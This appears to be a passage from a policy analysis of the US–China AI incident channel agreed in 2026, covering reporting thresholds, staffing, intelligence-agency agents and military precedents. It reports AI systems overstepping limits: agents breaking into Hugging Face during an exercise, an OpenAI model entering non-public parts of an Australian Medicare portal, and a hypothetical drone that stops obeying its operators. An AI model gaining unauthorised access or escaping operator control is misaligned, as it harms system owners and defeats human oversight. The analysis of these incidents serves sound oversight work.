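In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covered only that decision, though it is sometimes described as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command altogether. It left both countries free to use AI in early-warning systems, for example, and did not require either to report a failure. Sullivan said he advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly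 interested".

### The agreement of September 2026

The Trump administration changed its mind in spring 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists (Brookings, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the governments would hold a dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). By July, according to Quartz (2026), China had not chosen which ministries to send and wanted technical rather than political talks.

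That month, nearly 700 agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. The break-in showed that a company could lose control of its agents without any government intending an attack. Bessent focused on the incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the September summit, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

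The official American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese one is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). They differ slightly, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows by quoting both:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
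| Status of the talks | The countries have "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The difference in names could affect which incidents get reported. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", and the White House stated that both leaders had agreed to use it for "the applicable emerging technologies". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. If American officials take "super intelligence" to mean only the most capable models, they might not report a failure in simple recognition software, such as the one in the ambulance example. Chinese officials could reasonably expect a report, because their text refers to AI in general.

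### The November meetings

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations, an American non-profit, that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as also expecting the two countries to exchange advice on testing models before release and on keeping human judgement "firmly in command". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not mention these subjects.

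Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The governments also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship.

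The next day Bessent announced a more specific understanding on military AI, but described it in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that chose to attack a single truck would fall under the first version but probably not the second. Neither version would require either government to tell the other about a mistake.

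VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. Trump also told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

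It is unclear whether the AI dialogue due in November took place. Neither government appears to have announced a session. The Chinese Commerce Ministry did publicise the new Board of Trade's first meeting, held by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The silence about AI therefore suggests that the dialogue did not meet separately. Officials may have met in private, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. They announced nothing in November that settled how the incident channel would work. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

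### What the governments have not defined

To use the channel consistently, a government needs a threshold for when to notify the other side. The analysts VOA interviewed suggested different ones. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more messages, including some about near misses.

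Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separated accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Governments would find it easier to warn each other about attacks by criminals or terrorists, because neither would have to admit a mistake. Such warnings would also fit Bessent's original aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

Triolo argued that both governments would first have to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such reports, a government may not know about an incident that it should warn the other about. The United States has no general federal requirement of this kind, although California requires some reports and New York will do so from January. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report serious ones within hours. These rules would probably cover an intrusion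 into a Chinese company's network, but it is less clear that they would cover a Chinese model that misbehaved on somebody else's network abroad.

The governments have not named the staff who would run the channel. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, either in the existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries: officials who know how to test models often have no power to make decisions, while those with power lack the technical knowledge. An expert on duty might recognise a dangerous failure at once but need hours to find someone who could approve a message to the other side. Bessent, who has led for the American side, runs the Treasury, which has no authority over military software.

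Bessent's word "promptly" is the only public indication of a deadline. As with the 1971 US–Soviet agreement, it is unclear when that period would begin.

The governments have also not announced how the recipient of a report should respond. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack. The two governments could reduce that risk by agreeing on a response, such as checking the sender's account against the recipient's own network logs before retaliating.

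The public texts neither include nor exclude military and intelligence systems. A Chinese diplomat could argue that "AI incidents" covers all of them. An American official could answer that a channel negotiated by the Treasury alongside a dialogue on "risks and benefits" was never meant for secret weapons. According to the Chinese text, the two militaries also want to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so the governments may intend to use that memorandum for military accidents.

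### The Medicare portal as a test

An incident in Australia shows how these gaps would affect a real case. In June 2026, during internal training and testing, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had opened records linked to individual patients. OpenAI reportedly learned of the entry in August and told the Australian government in September.

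Australia has no part in the US–China channel. But suppose the same model had entered a similar Chinese government service, and the two governments had already agreed on a threshold:

| Possible threshold | Would the entry count? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an AI agent, as Triolo suggests | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm, as Chan suggests | No, on OpenAI's account of the damage |
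| A risk of nuclear war, as in the 1971 agreement | No |

Even under Triolo's threshold, the US government could not have warned China before August, because OpenAI had not yet discovered the incident. A 72-hour deadline starting on discovery would have shortened the delay between August and September, but not the earlier one. Better monitoring by OpenAI would have helped more than a faster channel between Washington and Beijing. California's reporting law would probably not have helped, because nobody was injured.

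OpenAI did not need a diplomatic channel to tell Australia, but an American company might hesitate to contact the Chinese government because it could face legal trouble in both countries. A victim that suspects a state may also give more weight to the US government's word than to the company's. If Chinese engineers found traces of an American model in a government system, they could easily assume that a US intelligence agency had sent it. The US government could identify the company, confirm that the test was over and offer the company's logs as evidence, though Chinese officials might not believe it.

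### If an intelligence agency had run the agent

If the model belonged to an American intelligence agency and accessed the Australian portal by mistake during a training exercise, the agency's staff, not the company that built the model, would have to notice the error and decide whom to tell.

If the agent had breached a law or policy, staff would have to report the incident as a questionable intelligence activity. Otherwise they might not have to report it unless the agency thought it could embarrass the government. The duty to warn would probably not oblige the agency to tell Australia, because reading health statistics puts nobody in physical danger.

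The agency might still choose to tell Australia, because the two countries' intelligence services work together closely and Australian officials could find the traces themselves. The head of the agency could approve a report under the foreign disclosure rules, and Australia would be a trusted recipient. The public would be much less likely to hear about it than about OpenAI's mistake.

If the portal were Chinese, the agency would have little reason to speak. Its agent might have been on a Chinese network by mistake, but others might have been there on purpose, and explaining one could help China find the rest. American policy is also generally not to comment on intelligence operations. Silence would be reasonable if the agent had read some statistics and left. It would be far more dangerous if the agent had entered a system that Chinese commanders relied on in a crisis, because they could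 mistake the intrusion for the first stage of an attack.

China's intelligence agencies would face the same choice after a mistake on an American network. Neither government has publicly suggested that the incident channel would change that choice.

### How the military channels have worked

The American and Chinese militaries already have several ways to talk to each other, but China has often closed them when relations were bad, which is when they would have been most useful.

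The oldest is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air, but it did not provide an emergency line. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island without permission. For hours American diplomats could not get senior Chinese officials to answer their calls. China held the crew for 11 days while the two governments argued about an apology.

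The two countries agreed in 2008 to set up a telephone link between their defence ministries. In 2014 they signed two memoranda, neither written with autonomous systems in mind. One sets rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, such as keeping a safe distance. The other encourages them to notify each other of major military activities, but lets each side choose which ones.

These arrangements depend on politics. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled its talks between senior commanders, its annual defence policy talks and the maritime consultations. In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon after it had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call the Chinese defence minister the same day, but China refused the call, saying the United States had not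 created the right atmosphere. At Woodside that November, the two presidents agreed to restore military contacts, and the maritime consultations resumed in April 2024.

Chinese officials had a reason beyond protest, having long argued that American forces could best avoid accidents by staying away from China's coast, and that safety arrangements may encourage them to come closer. American officials see these arrangements as a minimum precaution that both sides need, whatever they think of each other. A similar disagreement could arise over AI if Chinese officials concluded that an incident channel made it easier for the United States to deploy risky systems.

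An earlier channel for computer incidents did not last either. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed on regular talks about cybercrime and a hotline for problems that arose from them, but the talks had lapsed by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times reports that officials in Washington came to believe such agreements had put American companies at a disadvantage, which may make them wary of a new one.

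Military contacts improved in 2026. Pete Hegseth became the first defence secretary to accompany a president to China, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*, though he does not seem to have met his Chinese counterpart separately. Global Times (2026) reports that officers held maritime talks in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November, and reviewed how the two sides had followed the rules for encounters. A working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Neither government appears to have announced that the memorandum promised in September was ready, or that the maritime talks or the working group had covered AI.

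On 16 November the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures, but the Shenzhen meeting and the Shanghai talks still went ahead that week. This is encouraging, but a collision or a crisis over Taiwan would test the contacts more severely than tighter chip rules. Triolo thought the AI channel could stay useful in tense periods if the two sides protected the sensitive information they exchanged.

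### Proposals for military AI

The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is the most detailed model for reporting accidents with autonomous military systems. It followed years of near misses and collisions between warships shadowing each other. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships, and to use agreed signals when manoeuvring close together. They also promised to exchange information about collisions and other incidents that caused damage. Officers from both sides met every year to discuss complaints in private, which let them admit mistakes without a public quarrel.

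In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation. A US–China version could require drone boats and aircraft to keep a minimum distance from the other side's crewed vessels and to show a signal when no human is steering them. It could also require each side to warn the other if one of its drones left its assigned area.

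This approach is attractive because it governs behaviour that both sides can observe. American sailors could see whether a Chinese drone boat kept its distance without knowing anything about its software. If one of the two drone boats that collided off California in 2025 had been Chinese, the two navies would have had to explain the collision to each other.

The two countries could add such rules to their 2014 memorandum and discuss violations at the maritime consultations. They would first have to settle the status of uncrewed craft. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines while the ship that had launched it was nearby, and kept it for five days. The United States called this unlawful, while China said it had only wanted to identify an unknown object and protect shipping.

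An incidents agreement would be of little use for software mistakes that foreign officers can't observe, such as the one in the ambulance example. It could require the United States to report a mistaken strike on a Chinese supply ship, but probably not to explain the software.

Multilateral efforts include more countries but impose weaker duties. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on states to test their systems, train their operators and keep the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but not China or Russia. It is not legally binding and does not require states to report failures to each other.

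REAIM, a series of international summits on responsible military AI, began in The Hague in February 2023, where both the United States and China supported a general call to action. At Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a more detailed plan, but China did not. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present supported the final declaration, and the United States and China did not. The summits have helped governments compare their policies, but the two countries that matter most for the incident channel have become less willing to endorse the summits' documents.

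States have debated autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, but they work by consensus, so a few governments can block a treaty. In December 2024 the General Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on other military uses of AI. Neither process appears to have created a duty to report failures. The discussions concentrate on which weapons should be lawful and how much control humans should have over them, and none of the rules under discussion would require a state to disclose that its software had failed.

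For now, a bilateral agreement therefore looks more achievable than a global one. But according to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic short-term aim was to discuss how each country sees the risks.

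### Objections and replies

A useful warning about a failure rarely needs to give the cause. This matters because military officers may object that a report of one failure would tell a rival how to cause another, as the warning about low sunlight could. Suppose an American surveillance drone stops obeying its operators and heads for the Chinese coast. A message to China could give the drone's position, say it is unarmed, and say the United States would not object if China shot it down. China's radar would soon reveal most of this anyway. The objection is much stronger against exchanges meant to help engineers learn, because those would have to include the cause.

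A government might also send false reports. It could pass off a deliberate probe of the other side's defences as a software error, or send a reassuring message just before an attack. No agreement can prevent this, but the recipient can stay on guard and check the message against its own evidence, as American officers checked false computer warnings of Soviet missiles. This check works less well on computer networks, where an intruder can alter records and an accident can leave the same traces as an attack. A government that repeatedly claimed accidents would also soon lose credibility.

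An honest report about an AI agent used for intelligence could amount to an admission of spying. Governments could partly avoid this by agreeing that a report is not an admission of responsibility, and that the sender need not explain what the system was meant to do. But if an American agency reported that it had lost control of one of its agents in a Chinese ministry's systems, Chinese officials would infer that the agent was there to spy.

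The two governments could instead leave ordinary spying out of the agreement and cover only a short list of systems where any intrusion could be dangerous, such as hospitals and nuclear command. Sisson argued that the leaders of both countries should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command. Such an incident would also be the most damaging to admit, because the admission would reveal that an agency's software could get into the other side's most sensitive network. An agency might quietly withdraw its agent if it expected to escape notice, but if it expected discovery, it would have a much stronger reason to warn the other side before its commanders found the agent and drew their own conclusions.
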